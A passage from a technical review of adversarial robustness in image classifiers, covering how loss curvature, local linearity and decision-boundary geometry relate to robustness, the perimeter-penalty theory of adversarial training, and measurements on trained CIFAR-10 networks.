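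A linear classifier with two classes shows how far the measures can diverge. Let F(x) = w·x + b, and let p be the probability of the correct class. The cross-entropy is

L = −log p = log(1 + e⁻ᶠ⁽ˣ⁾).

Its derivative with respect to F is −(1 − p), so the input gradient is

g = −(1 − p)w.

As F rises, p rises at the rate p(1 − p). Differentiating g once more therefore gives

H = p(1 − p) wwᵀ.

This matrix has one non-zero eigenvalue, p(1 − p)‖w‖², and its eigenvector points along w. The loss is therefore curved everywhere, even though the boundary is flat. Since the gradient g has length (1 − p)‖w‖, the eigenvalue equals p‖w‖‖g‖. For images that the classifier labels with confidence, p is close to 1, so the curvature shrinks in proportion to the gradient, but the normalised curvature, p‖w‖, does not shrink.

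The first row below is for the classifier from the first section, which has 3,072 weights of 0.01 or −0.01 and a score difference of 0.5. The other rows are for the same classifier with its weights and bias multiplied by 10 and by 30, which changes its confidence but not its boundary. The last column uses an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Scores multiplied by | Probability of correct class | Length of gradient | Largest eigenvalue of H | γ |
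|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 0.21 | 0.072 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 99.3% | 0.037 | 0.20 | 4.6 |
| 30 | 99.99997% | 0.000005 | 0.00008 | 13.9 |

In every row the gradient alignment is 1, the boundary curvature is 0, and the boundary is 0.90 away in Euclidean distance, so an attacker needs the same perturbation to fool all three classifiers. The third classifier is almost perfectly linear at this image when measured by its Hessian, but by far the least linear of the three when measured by γ, because its loss is flat at the image and climbs steeply before the edge of the budget.

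### Why ReLU networks need a finite scale

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so the second derivatives of its scores are zero inside each piece and undefined at the kinks between pieces. Its loss can still have a non-zero Hessian, but that curvature comes entirely from the cross-entropy, as it does for the linear classifier, so a Hessian computed at a single point misses every change in the network's slope between pieces.

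Suppose the slope of the loss along some line is 1 for the first 0.01 from the image and 5 after that. The second derivative at the image is zero. The finite-difference formula gives zero for h = 0.005, 200 for h = 0.02, and 4 for h = 1. Each number is the average rate at which the slope changes over the distance h, and none is more correct than the others. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues prefer a finite h because an attacker moves a finite distance and the change in slope over that distance matters. Eigenvalues computed with different values of h are not directly comparable.

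Gradient alignment and γ both compare the image with other points in the budget, so they measure linearity at a finite scale, and neither needs second derivatives. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used the linear prediction error to check that ReLU networks behave like smooth functions at this scale. They set varying fractions of the entries to zero in FGSM perturbations and random corners of the 8/255 box, which reduces a perturbation's Euclidean length without changing its ℓ∞ size. Over 512 CIFAR-10 test images, the error depended strongly on the Euclidean length and was much larger in the FGSM direction than in random ones, for both an ordinary and an adversarially trained network.

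The alternative is to replace the ReLU. Qin and colleagues use softplus, log(1 + eˣ). Paiton and colleagues use ELU, which is also smooth, and found that it had little effect on accuracy with or without an attack. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) shows that in a two-layer network with a smooth activation function, the input Hessian depends directly on that function's second derivative. But smoothness alone does not make a pointwise Hessian reliable. The sharper softplus log(1 + e^(βx))/β approaches the ReLU as β grows. Its second derivative is β/4 at zero, but close to zero beyond a distance of a few times 1/β. For large β, the Hessian at most images would therefore capture almost none of the network's bending.

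### Sharpness with respect to the weights

Many papers on robustness also discuss flatness with respect to the weights, which is how slowly the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values while the data stay fixed. This involves the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) in the weights rather than in the input, but papers often use the same names for both. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026), for instance, measures "loss curvature" with the Hessian in the weights.

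For the linear classifier, the input Hessian is p(1 − p)wwᵀ and the Hessian in the weights is p(1 − p)xxᵀ. Both shrink as the classifier becomes very confident, but the first grows with the length of the weight vector and the second with the length of the image. In a ReLU network, doubling the weights and biases of one layer and halving the weights of the next changes the sharpness in the weights but leaves every output, and therefore all four measures of linearity, unchanged.

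The two kinds of flatness may still go together in trained networks. *S2AP* (2025) credits Wu and colleagues with showing in 2020 that adversarial training implicitly reduces sharpness in the weights. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) uses a theorem that curvature in the weights bounds curvature in the input, given a squared-error loss and an approximation to the Hessian. However, *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports that common forms of regularisation often produce sharper minima but better robustness, though to average-case perturbations rather than attacks. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) notes that a linear model trained on separable data can drive its Hessian in the weights to zero just by growing its weights and becoming more confident. Sharpness in the weights is therefore poor evidence about linearity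 in the input.

### Curvature and the smallest fooling perturbation

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues connect the input Hessian to robustness by treating the loss near an image as quadratic. They consider two classes and a correctly classified image. The classifier makes a mistake when the loss reaches a threshold t, which is ln 2 for the cross-entropy. The loss gap c = t − L(x) is the amount that the attacker has to add. Let ν be the largest eigenvalue of H, assumed not to be negative, and let r be the shortest perturbation, in Euclidean length, that fools the quadratic model. Their Theorem 1 gives the lower bound

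‖r‖ ≥ (‖g‖/ν) · ( √(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1 ).

The proof is short. Because r fools the model, it raises the loss by at least c:

g·r + ½rᵀHr ≥ c.

The product g·r is at most ‖g‖‖r‖, which it reaches only if r points along the gradient. Since ν is the largest eigenvalue, rᵀHr is at most ν‖r‖². Writing α for ‖r‖ gives

‖g‖α + ½να² ≥ c.

The left side grows with α, so α must be at least the positive value at which the two sides are equal. Solving this quadratic equation gives the bound. As ν approaches zero, the bound approaches c/‖g‖, the distance for a linear loss.

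An upper bound comes from an attacker who moves only along u, the unit eigenvector with eigenvalue ν. The slope in that direction is |g·u|, and the same equation gives

‖r‖ ≤ (|g·u|/ν) · ( √(1 + 2νc/(g·u)²) − 1 ).

The table shows both bounds for a gradient of length 1 and a loss gap of 1, with |g·u| = 0.5 for the upper bound. (With the cross-entropy the gap cannot exceed 0.69, so these are illustrative numbers.)

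| Curvature ν | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 12 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 24 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

With the gradient and the gap held fixed, raising the curvature from 0 to 24 cuts the guaranteed distance to a quarter. Most of this loss occurs in the first few units of curvature. The paper's simplified lower bound, c/‖g‖ − 2νc²/‖g‖³, is much weaker and falls to zero in this example at a curvature of 0.5.

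The bounds are equal when the gradient points along u, because |g·u| then equals ‖g‖. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found the two directions fairly close in an adversarially fine-tuned CIFAR-10 network, with an average cosine of 0.90. The table's last row shows that even a poor match matters less as curvature grows.

Only upward curvature lowers the guaranteed distance. Where the loss bends downwards, it rises by less than the gradient predicts, so an attacker needs a larger perturbation. A measure such as γ, which takes the absolute value of the error, counts this harmless bending as nonlinearity too.

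### Bounding the loss over the whole budget

Qin and colleagues' Proposition 4.1 does without the quadratic approximation. For any perturbation δ in the budget,

|L(x + δ) − L(x)| ≤ |g·δ| + γ(ε, x).

To prove it, add and subtract the first-order prediction:

L(x + δ) − L(x) = g·δ + [ L(x + δ) − L(x) − g·δ ].

The bound follows from the triangle inequality, since the term in brackets is at most γ in absolute value by definition. It requires only that the loss have a first derivative at x, and it holds at any distance within the budget.

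The two-pixel loss from the previous section, 1 + 2δ₁ + δ₂ − 30δ₁δ₂ with ε = 0.1, shows how tight the bound is. The prediction error is 30|δ₁δ₂|, which reaches its maximum, γ = 0.3, at the corners. At the worst corner, (0.10, −0.10), the gradient term is 0.1, so the bound on the change in loss is 0.4, which equals the actual rise. At the FGSM corner, (0.10, 0.10), the gradient term is 0.3 and the bound is 0.6, but the loss doesn't change because the gradient term and the −30δ₁δ₂ term cancel.

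Under an ℓ∞ budget, |g·δ| is at most ε‖g‖₁. If

L(x) + ε‖g‖₁ + γ < ln 2,

no attack within the budget can succeed. In principle this is a guarantee. In practice, researchers estimate γ with PGD, and an estimate that may be too low cannot guarantee anything.

The bound in the proposition protects an image only if both of its terms are small. Qin and colleagues argue that a small γ can be enough alone, because the cross-entropy cannot easily be steep without also being curved. In the linear classifier, the single non-zero eigenvalue of H equals ‖g‖²p/(1 − p), so at a given confidence the curvature can be zero only if the gradient is zero.

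To extend this argument to networks, they use the Gauss–Newton matrix, G. It is the Hessian that the loss would have if the scores were exactly linear in the input. They write

L(x + δ) = L(x) + g·δ + ½δᵀGδ + e(δ),

where e(δ) is whatever the first three terms leave out. Rearranging shows that ½δᵀGδ is at most γ + |e(δ)|. For the cross-entropy they also prove that (g·δ)² is at most δᵀGδ/p, where p is the probability of the correct class. Together, these give

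|g·δ| ≤ √( 2(γ + |e(δ)|) / p ).

If the network classifies the image with reasonable confidence and e(δ) is negligible, the gradient term must therefore be small when γ is small. In the first row of the logistic table, the formula gives an upper bound of 0.62 on the gradient term for the FGSM perturbation, and the true value is 0.36.

The weak point is e(δ), which includes the curvature of the network's scores. In principle, this curvature could exactly cancel that of the cross-entropy. The loss would then be steep but perfectly linear, and γ would be zero without giving any protection. The argument makes this case look unlikely but does not rule it out. Qin and colleagues got better results on some datasets, ImageNet in particular, when they also penalised the gradient term.

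### Can a network be too linear?

For a loss with no curvature, the distance to a mistake is exactly c/‖g‖ in Euclidean length and c/‖g‖₁ in the ℓ∞ norm. Linearity thus protects an image only if the gradient is small relative to the loss gap. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the condition is

ε‖g‖₁ < c.

With a loss gap of 1, a perturbation of length 0.20 is enough to change the classification if the loss is linear with a gradient of length 5. If the gradient has length 1 and the curvature is 24, the perturbation must have length at least 0.25, so the more linear loss is less robust in this example.

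This settles most of the apparent conflict between Goodfellow and colleagues and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues over whether linearity makes networks fragile or robust. A linear model with thousands of small weights is fragile because its score is steep in the ℓ∞ norm, and extra upward curvature in its loss would not make it safer. Theorem 1 compares losses with the same gradient and gap, and among these, the least curved one has the largest guaranteed distance.

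Goodfellow and colleagues' proposed remedy, a network whose output stays constant around each training image, also fits this account. Such a network would have no gradient, no curvature and a γ of zero within the attacker's perturbation budget. All its nonlinearity would lie outside that budget.

The theorem cannot support the stronger claim by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues that linearity is the source of the robustness that adversarial training produces. It holds the gradient and the loss gap fixed, but training can change both along with the curvature. A network might become robust mainly because its loss is less steep, with lower curvature as a side effect. Measuring how much each contributes to robustness requires experiments that separate their effects.

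### What the quadratic approximation leaves out

Theorem 1 applies to a quadratic with the same value, gradient and Hessian as the loss at one point. The three logistic classifiers show how this quadratic can be a poor approximation of the real loss. Their gradients point along the only curved direction, so the upper and lower bounds both equal the exact distance under the quadratic model. This distance is 0.91 for the first classifier, very close to the true distance of 0.90, but 2.4 for the second and 128 for the third. The third classifier is so confident that its gradient and Hessian at the image barely reflect the steep rise in the loss a short distance away.

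This is the gradient masking caused by scaling up a network's scores. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge the danger for small gradients, and the example shows that it also applies to small Hessian eigenvalues.

The theorem concerns Euclidean length, while most experiments use an ℓ∞ budget. For a CIFAR-10 image, a guaranteed Euclidean distance of d implies an ℓ∞ distance of only d/√3072 in the worst case, and the logistic classifiers are an example of that case.

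A true guarantee needs a limit on curvature over a whole region. *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks* (2020) bounds robustness through the size of the Hessian in a ball around the image, and *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) computes a guarantee from bounds on its eigenvalues. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, derive a formula with the same square root as Theorem 1. They replace the loss gap with the score difference F, and the eigenvalue ν with a constant K such that

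‖∇F(x + δ) − ∇F(x)‖ ≤ K‖δ‖ for every δ.

No perturbation shorter than

( √(‖∇F‖² + 2KF) − ‖∇F‖ ) / K

can then make the rival class win, and the smallest such distance over all rival classes is a guarantee for the image. For a linear classifier K is zero, and the formula reduces to F/‖w‖. It gives 0.90 for all three logistic classifiers, because multiplying the scores changes F and ‖w‖ by the same factor.

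K is hard to find, so Entesari and colleagues calculate an upper bound for it layer by layer. If this bound is far above the true value, the guaranteed distance is needlessly short. The method also requires smooth activation functions, because the gradient of a ReLU network can jump at a kink, and any jump, however small, rules out a finite K.

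## Theory of why training on worst-case inputs flattens a boundary

The Taylor bounds relate curvature to robustness, but they don't explain why adversarial training would reduce curvature. Mathematicians have found a reason for an idealised version of the method with two classes and a loss that counts mistakes. In that version, minimising the worst-case loss is the same as minimising the ordinary error plus a penalty on the size of the decision boundary.

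### Adversarial risk as a perimeter penalty

The perimeter of a region is the length of its boundary in two dimensions, its surface area in three, and the corresponding measure in higher dimensions. One way to estimate the length of a curve is to draw a band that extends a distance ε on either side of it and divide the band's area by 2ε. The estimate approaches the true length as ε shrinks. A nonlocal perimeter keeps ε fixed, so how much each piece of boundary contributes depends on what lies within ε of it.

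A classifier with labels 0 and 1 amounts to a region A, the set of inputs that it labels 1. Let ρ₁(B) be the share of all data that lies in a set B and has label 1, and define ρ₀(B) likewise. The ordinary risk is the share of data that the classifier gets wrong,

R(A) = ρ₀(A) + ρ₁(outside A).

The adversarial risk R_ε(A) is the share on which an attacker with budget ε can cause a mistake. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, proved that

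R_ε(A) = R(A) + ε Per_ε(A),

where the nonlocal perimeter is

Per_ε(A) = (1/ε) [ ρ₀(points outside A but within ε of it) + ρ₁(points in A but within ε of its outside) ].

The proof splits the adversarial risk as TRADES does, into the natural error, R(A), and the boundary error, which is the term in brackets. Treating the boundary error as a perimeter is new, and it makes a large body of geometry applicable. The identity is exact for every budget, norm and data distribution.

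The penalty depends on how much data lies in the band around the boundary rather than on the band's area, so a boundary can wind through an empty region without increasing it. Bungert and colleagues give an example in which a straight boundary has the lowest possible ordinary risk but a larger nonlocal perimeter than a curved one. Adversarial training can therefore require a more complicated boundary, as Mądry and colleagues inferred from their smallest networks, and still remove ripples that run through dense data.

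The same paper shows that very narrow features of a decision region never lower the adversarial risk. If a classifier assigns label 1 to a region A, we can enlarge A by adding every outside point that no ball of radius ε lying wholly outside A can cover. The set of points within ε of A stays the same, so the attacker gains no new targets with label 0. Points with label 1 end up no closer to the outside, so the adversarial risk cannot rise. The same reasoning applies to trimming thin spikes off A. With a Euclidean budget, at least one optimal classifier has a boundary whose direction changes continuously.

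Other optimal classifiers can be rough. Suppose the data are four points at the corners of a square with side 2ε, and opposite corners share a label. Any boundary that stays outside the four balls of radius ε around these points has zero adversarial risk, whatever its shape between them.

### A wavy boundary on the unit square

Suppose data are spread evenly over a unit square, an attack can move each input by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.02, and the true boundary between the labels is a wavy line of length 1.5. A classifier that follows this line exactly makes no ordinary errors, but the band within reach of an attack is 0.04 wide and contains about 6% of the data (1.5 × 0.04). A straight boundary of length 1 has only about 4% within reach. Straightening the boundary therefore lowers the adversarial risk if it misclassifies less than 2% of the data.

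That condition is stricter than necessary, because a misclassified point inside the band counts only once. The adversarial risk of the straight boundary is 0.04 plus the share of data that is misclassified and lies more than 0.02 from the boundary. The table compares the straight boundary with three zigzag boundaries, each of length 1.5, that rise and fall by equal amounts around the straight line.

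| Complete zigzags | Height above and below the line | Misclassified by the straight boundary | Adversarial risk, straight | Adversarial risk, zigzag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.042 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.056 | 0.028 | 0.052 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

Straightening the five zigzags lowers the worst-case training objective even though it misclassifies 2.8% of the data, but straightening the single large zigzag does not lower it. The penalty removes zigzags not much larger than the perturbation budget and keeps the boundary's overall shape.

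### Small budgets and mean curvature flow

Bungert and Stinson (2022), in *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning*, studied what happens as the budget shrinks to zero. If the data densities vary continuously, the nonlocal perimeter approaches an ordinary perimeter in which each piece of boundary counts in proportion to the density of data there:

R_ε(A) ≈ R(A) + ε ∫ (ρ₀ + ρ₁) dS,

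where the integral runs over the boundary of A, and ρ₀ and ρ₁ now stand for densities. The convergence is of a kind, called Gamma-convergence, that mathematicians use to show that the minimisers of a series of problems approach a minimiser of the limiting problem. A classifier with the lowest possible ordinary risk is called a Bayes classifier, and there can be several. Under further conditions, the optimal robust classifiers approach the Bayes classifier with the smallest weighted perimeter, so a very small budget acts as a tie-breaker.

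A penalty on length affects curvature because a bent boundary gets shorter when it moves towards the inside of the bend. If a circle's radius r shrinks by t, its circumference falls by 2πt. Dividing this reduction by the original circumference and by t gives 1/r, the circle's curvature. A straight line stays the same length when it moves sideways. Under mean curvature flow, each point of a boundary moves inwards at a speed equal to the sum of its principal curvatures, so sharp bends move fastest. A circle of radius 1 vanishes after 0.5 units of time and a circle of radius 0.1 after 0.005.

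García Trillos and Murray (2022), in *Adversarial Classification*, derived a condition that optimal robust boundaries must satisfy, and connected it with such flows by treating the budget as time. Suppose that A expands very slightly at a boundary point x, where n is the outward unit normal. Some points with label 0, at a distance ε outside, come within the attacker's reach, and some with label 1, at a distance ε inside, become safe. At an optimum the two effects balance:

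ρ₁(x − εn) ∏(1 − εκᵢ) = ρ₀(x + εn) ∏(1 + εκᵢ).

The κᵢ are the principal curvatures, positive where A bulges outwards. The products give the area of a small patch of boundary after it shifts inwards or outwards by ε, relative to its original area. In the plane, with ε = 0.02 and a bulge of radius 0.2, κ is 5 and the two factors are 0.9 and 1.1. The boundary can keep this bulge only if label 1 is 22% denser just inside than label 0 is just outside.

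When ε is small and the Bayes boundary is smooth, the condition places the optimal robust boundary inside the Bayes boundary by a distance of about

(ε/g) (ρH + ∂ρ/∂n).

Here ρ is the total density, H is the sum of the principal curvatures, and g is the rate at which ρ₀ − ρ₁ grows with distance outwards. The first term flattens bends, as mean curvature flow does. The second term moves the boundary towards sparser data and can create new bends.

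In *A mean curvature flow arising in adversarial training*, Bungert, Laux and Stinson (2024) proved that a modified training scheme, which reduces the nonlocal perimeter in small steps, approximates a weighted mean curvature flow as the budget goes to zero. They suggest that adversarial training may work because it locally minimises the length of the boundary. The proof does not cover the usual algorithm, which updates a network's weights by gradient descent.

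The theory gives a strong reason for the boundary's principal curvatures to balance, but a much weaker one for each of them to be small. In high dimensions, the curvatures can have a small sum without the boundary being flat. A saddle can bend strongly upwards in some directions and equally strongly downwards in others, and the products in the balance condition then cancel. Even very slight bending adds up, however, if it has the same sign in every direction. For a CIFAR-10 image with a Euclidean budget of 0.5, suppose that all 3,071 principal curvatures are 0.001, as on a sphere of radius 1,000. Label 1 would then have to be about 22 times as dense just inside the boundary as label 0 is just outside.

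### The price of smoothing

Straightening a boundary moves it away from the Bayes boundary. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) proved an upper bound on this movement in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*. They measure it by the Hausdorff distance, the farthest that any point of one region lies from the other. Within any bounded part of the input space, this distance is at most a constant times √ε if the Bayes boundary can have corners but not cusps, and at most a constant times ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth. The result holds for any norm, although for the ℓ∞ norm "smooth" has a special meaning that includes certain polygons.

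An earlier bound by Morris and Murray was proportional to ε^(1/(d+2)), where d is the input dimension. For ε = 0.02 and d = 3,072, that factor is 0.999, so the bound is almost uninformative, whereas √ε is 0.14. The new exponents do not depend on d, but in the smooth case the constant typically grows in proportion to d.

A right-angled corner shows where the square root comes from. Rounding it off with an arc of radius r shortens the boundary by (2 − π/2)r, which reduces adversarial errors by about 0.43εr. The arc also cuts off an area proportional to r². The two labels are almost equally common near the Bayes boundary and the difference between them grows with distance, so the increase in ordinary errors is proportional to r³. The best r balances this increase against the reduction in adversarial errors, which makes it proportional to √ε. With the densities that Morris and colleagues use,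 the corner's tip retreats by about 1.1√ε, or 0.16 when ε = 0.02. Under similar assumptions, a disc of radius 1 shrinks by only about ε.

Shifting a smooth boundary by an amount proportional to ε adds ordinary errors proportional to ε², so a small shift reduces accuracy only slightly. Morris and colleagues contrast their result with earlier examples in which no linear classifier is both accurate and robust. They agree with Nakkiran, who had attributed the conflict between accuracy and robustness in such cases to classifiers that are too simple. On this view, the measured loss of accuracy from adversarial training comes largely from limited networks and limited data.

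The theorem assumes that ρ₀ − ρ₁ grows at least in proportion to distance from the Bayes boundary, and that the data have positive density everywhere. These assumptions exclude the noise-free labels of the unit-square example and the empty regions between natural images. A version for finite training sets holds with high probability, but even the paper's most optimistic estimate, which was not proved sufficient, requires more than (1/ε)ᵈ examples. For ε = 0.02, that is 2,500 in two dimensions and more than 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ in 3,072 dimensions, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images.

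### From ideal classifiers to deep networks

Most of these results assume that the attacker finds the true worst case, that the classifier can be any region, and that there are two classes. None of this holds for a network trained with PGD. If PGD misses some adversarial examples, the penalty covers only the points that PGD can break, so a network can lower the penalty by masking its gradients without shortening its boundary. The usual weight update also relies on Danskin's theorem, which assumes a unique worst perturbation. Bungert and Schmitt (2026), in *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation*, consider this assumption too strong for most real cases.

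Training may also fail to reach the minimum the theory describes. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) proves this for linear logistic regression under ℓ∞ attacks. For any budget and any number of steps, there is a dataset on which gradient descent stays above the lowest possible loss by an amount that depends only on the budget.

For a differentiable loss and a small perturbation budget ε, adversarial training approximately adds ε times the average size of the input gradient to the ordinary training loss, a relation that Bungert and Stinson trace to Finlay and Oberman. The added term penalises the steepness of the loss but not its curvature.

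A more basic problem is that, with finite data, many different boundaries can have zero perimeter penalty. The penalty is zero whenever a network correctly classifies every point in the box of allowed perturbations around each training image, wherever the boundary runs outside those boxes. The wide network of Mądry and colleagues came close to this on its training images. If its boundary is also flat outside the boxes, the penalty on the training set cannot be the reason, and the explanation would have to be the network's design or gradient descent's tendency to reach some equally good solutions rather than others.

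*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) narrows part of the gap between theory and practice by studying networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, finite training data and weight decay, which penalises large weights. The training objective adds to the ordinary loss a penalty on how far the score f can move in the harmful direction within the budget. As the numbers of images and neurons grow without limit, and the budget and weight decay shrink at matching rates, the best networks approach, at least along a subsequence, a classifier with the lowest ordinary loss. Among classifiers with that loss, it has the smallest combination of average gradient size and complexity.

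Under an ℓ∞ budget, the relevant measure of gradient size is ‖∇f‖₁. Penalising it favours gradients with few non-zero entries, and therefore boundaries parallel to the axes. On a two-dimensional toy problem, ordinary training produced a strongly oscillating boundary, while adversarial training produced a short one with sections parallel to the axes.

The norm also affects which boundary shapes have a low penalty. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the band around a piece of boundary with unit normal n extends a Euclidean distance of ε‖n‖₁ on either side. A diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1) has length √2, and its band is √2 times as wide as that of an axis-parallel line. A staircase between the same points has length 2, and its band is as wide as that of an axis-parallel line. If the steps are much larger than ε, the two bands have almost the same area, so the penalties are almost equal for evenly spread data.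 The ℓ∞ penalty therefore removes back-and-forth ripples but hardly favours a straight diagonal over a staircase.

Lunk and colleagues also found that training deep networks with ℓ∞ attacks (ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50s on ImageNet) lowered the average ‖∇f‖₁ and made the gradients sparser. Neither stronger weight decay nor training with ℓ2 attacks increased sparsity by the measure they used for that comparison, which supports the idea that the shape of the budget matters. These results do not confirm that the boundary became flatter, because a boundary can bend sharply even if the gradients at the images are small and sparse.

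### Predictions for real networks

The size of a boundary can be measured without computing curvature. By a classical result in geometry, the average number of times random lines cross a surface is proportional to its area. Counting label changes along short random segments near test images would therefore show whether adversarial training shrinks the boundary there. The unit-square example also predicts that fine ripples disappear at smaller training budgets than coarse ones.

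A second test measures the principal curvatures at boundary points. Products of the Hessian with random tangent vectors are enough to estimate the sum of these curvatures. If the perimeter penalty affects the boundary, adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget should bring this sum closer to zero where the data density is even, but large curvatures of opposite sign could remain. If every curvature shrinks, the perimeter penalty alone does not explain the flattening.

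The most direct test of the 2026 bounds would use artificial data with a known Bayes boundary. Quadrupling a small ℓ2 budget should double how far a corner of the boundary retreats, but quadruple how far a smoothly curved section shifts.

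## Measurements of loss surfaces and decision boundaries in trained networks

The perimeter theory describes ideal classifiers. To study real ones, researchers usually compare two networks of the same design, one trained on unaltered images and one on adversarial examples. Because the researchers control the training method, this comparison tests experimentally whether adversarial training reduces curvature. It shows only a correlation between reduced curvature and robustness, because adversarial training also changes how steep, confident and accurate a network is.

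### Curvature of the loss

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared networks before and after a short period of adversarial training. They first trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and another on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, in the ordinary way. They then fine-tuned each network on adversarial examples made with DeepFool, for 20 more passes through the training set on CIFAR-10 and ten on SVHN. They preferred fine-tuning to adversarial training from scratch because it isolates the effect of the adversarial examples from the other effects of a full training run. Because they used DeepFool fine-tuning, their results are only indirect evidence about PGD training.

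They used finite differences to estimate all 3,072 eigenvalues of the input Hessian at each of 100 random test images, then sorted each image's eigenvalues and averaged the sorted lists. Before fine-tuning, a few eigenvalues were large and most were close to zero, so the loss curved strongly in a few directions and hardly at all in the rest. Fine-tuning greatly reduced the large eigenvalues on both datasets.

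Fine-tuning also changed the direction of the remaining curvature. Over 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the average cosine between the input gradient and the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue rose from 0.43 to 0.90. For two random directions in this space, it would be about 0.02. In a two-class linear classifier the cosine is exactly 1, because all the curvature comes from the cross-entropy and lies along the gradient. One would therefore expect this rise if fine-tuning made the network's scores more nearly linear and left mainly the curvature of the cross-entropy. This kind of curvature does little to mislead an attacker, because a step along the gradient then changes only the gradient's length. Curvature in other directions can also change the gradient's direction.

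Smaller eigenvalues could simply reflect a less steep loss, so *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) also reports normalised curvature. It compares a normally trained network with one trained on three-step PGD examples.

| Training | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gradient length | Size of Hessian | Normalised curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0.0% | 28.7 | about 10⁶ | about 10⁴ |
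| Three-step PGD | 77.2% | 56.2% | 0.31 | 0.75 | 2.17 |

The average gradient is 93 times shorter in the adversarially trained network, and the normalised curvature is more than 4,000 times lower. The shorter gradient alone cannot easily explain the drop in curvature, because in a linear classifier held at the same confidence it would lower the normalised curvature only by a factor of 93.

However, the exact factors are unreliable. For the ordinary network, the standard deviation of the normalised curvature is about ten times its mean, so a few images with very high curvature dominate the average, and the curvature at a typical image may have changed much less. A third network, trained with a penalty on the size of its gradient, ended with slightly lower normalised curvature than the adversarially trained one, so training can flatten the loss without adversarial examples.

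Srinivas and colleagues found that the sizes of the gradient and the Hessian differ between training and test images, but normalised curvature does not. Absolute measurements on training images may therefore not accurately describe the loss surface around new images.

### The error of the linear prediction

Qin and colleagues trained five wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, varying the strength of the training attack by using 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps of PGD. They tracked the local linearity error, γ, throughout training. They tested robustness with an attack that targets each wrong class in turn and counts as successful if any attempt changes the label.

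| PGD steps in training | γ on training images | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | order of 10 | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| 2 | order of 10 | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| 4 | order of 0.1 | 87.7% | 45.9% |
| 8 | order of 0.1 | 87.2% | 46.0% |
| 16 | order of 0.1 | 86.8% | 46.1% |

An error of 10 is very large for a cross-entropy loss, since a loss of 10 means the network gives the correct class a probability of about 0.005%. Any loss below 0.69 guarantees a correct label, and an error of 0.1 is about a seventh of that threshold.

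The two quantities change together, but in a single jump between two and four steps. Above four steps, quadrupling the length of the attack raised robust accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. The five networks therefore fall into two groups, which leaves open whether a moderate reduction in γ would bring a moderate gain in robustness. The comparison also doesn't include an ordinarily trained network. It shows that adversarial training produces a nearly linear loss only if the training attack is strong enough. A separate literature covers the failure of one-step attacks.

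Qin and colleagues measured these values of γ on training images. On the CIFAR-10 test set, they again found much larger values after two-step training than after 20-step training, so the difference also appears on images the networks had not seen during training.

Part of the agreement between γ and robust accuracy follows from the definitions. If a network is almost certain of an image's correct class and the loss gradient there is negligible, the linear approximation of the loss stays near zero, so γ equals the largest rise in the loss within the budget. A successful attack must raise the loss to at least 0.69, so γ must then be at least about 0.69 too. For such an image, a small γ is therefore nearly a restatement of the robustness rather than an explanation of it.

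The linear pieces of a ReLU network can be counted without finite differences or a search for a maximum. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* uses such counts and reports significantly less nonlinearity around test images in networks trained with DiffAI, a method that minimises a calculated upper bound on the worst-case loss. The association between robust training and linearity thus extends to a method that doesn't use gradient attacks to find training examples, although these counts are only a rough measure of bending.

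### Distance to the boundary

A flatter loss is weak evidence of where the decision boundary lies. In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) tracked the distance to the boundary across training epochs (passes through the training set). They used DeepFool to estimate the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances for 1,000 random images from each of the training and test sets. If DeepFool failed on an image, they added Gaussian noise and tried again until it succeeded.

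Under ordinary training, the average distance jumped after the first epoch and then declined, even late in training when accuracy had almost stopped changing. The distance was about the same for training and test images. The researchers saw this pattern on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. Overfitting does not explain the decline well, because the distance also fell while the test error was still improving.

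Mickisch and colleagues then replaced half of every training batch with PGD examples. On Fashion-MNIST, the average distance from the images to the decision boundary declined only slightly during training. On MNIST, it rose slightly and ended at nearly twice the ℓ2 distance reached by ordinary training. The architectures were unchanged, so a lack of capacity cannot explain why the boundary approaches the images in ordinary training, at least on these two simple datasets. The researchers did not report adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

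DeepFool gives only an upper bound on each distance. Because it relies on linear approximations, it probably overestimates the distance more where the network is less linear. If so, the true difference between the two training methods is larger than the measured one.

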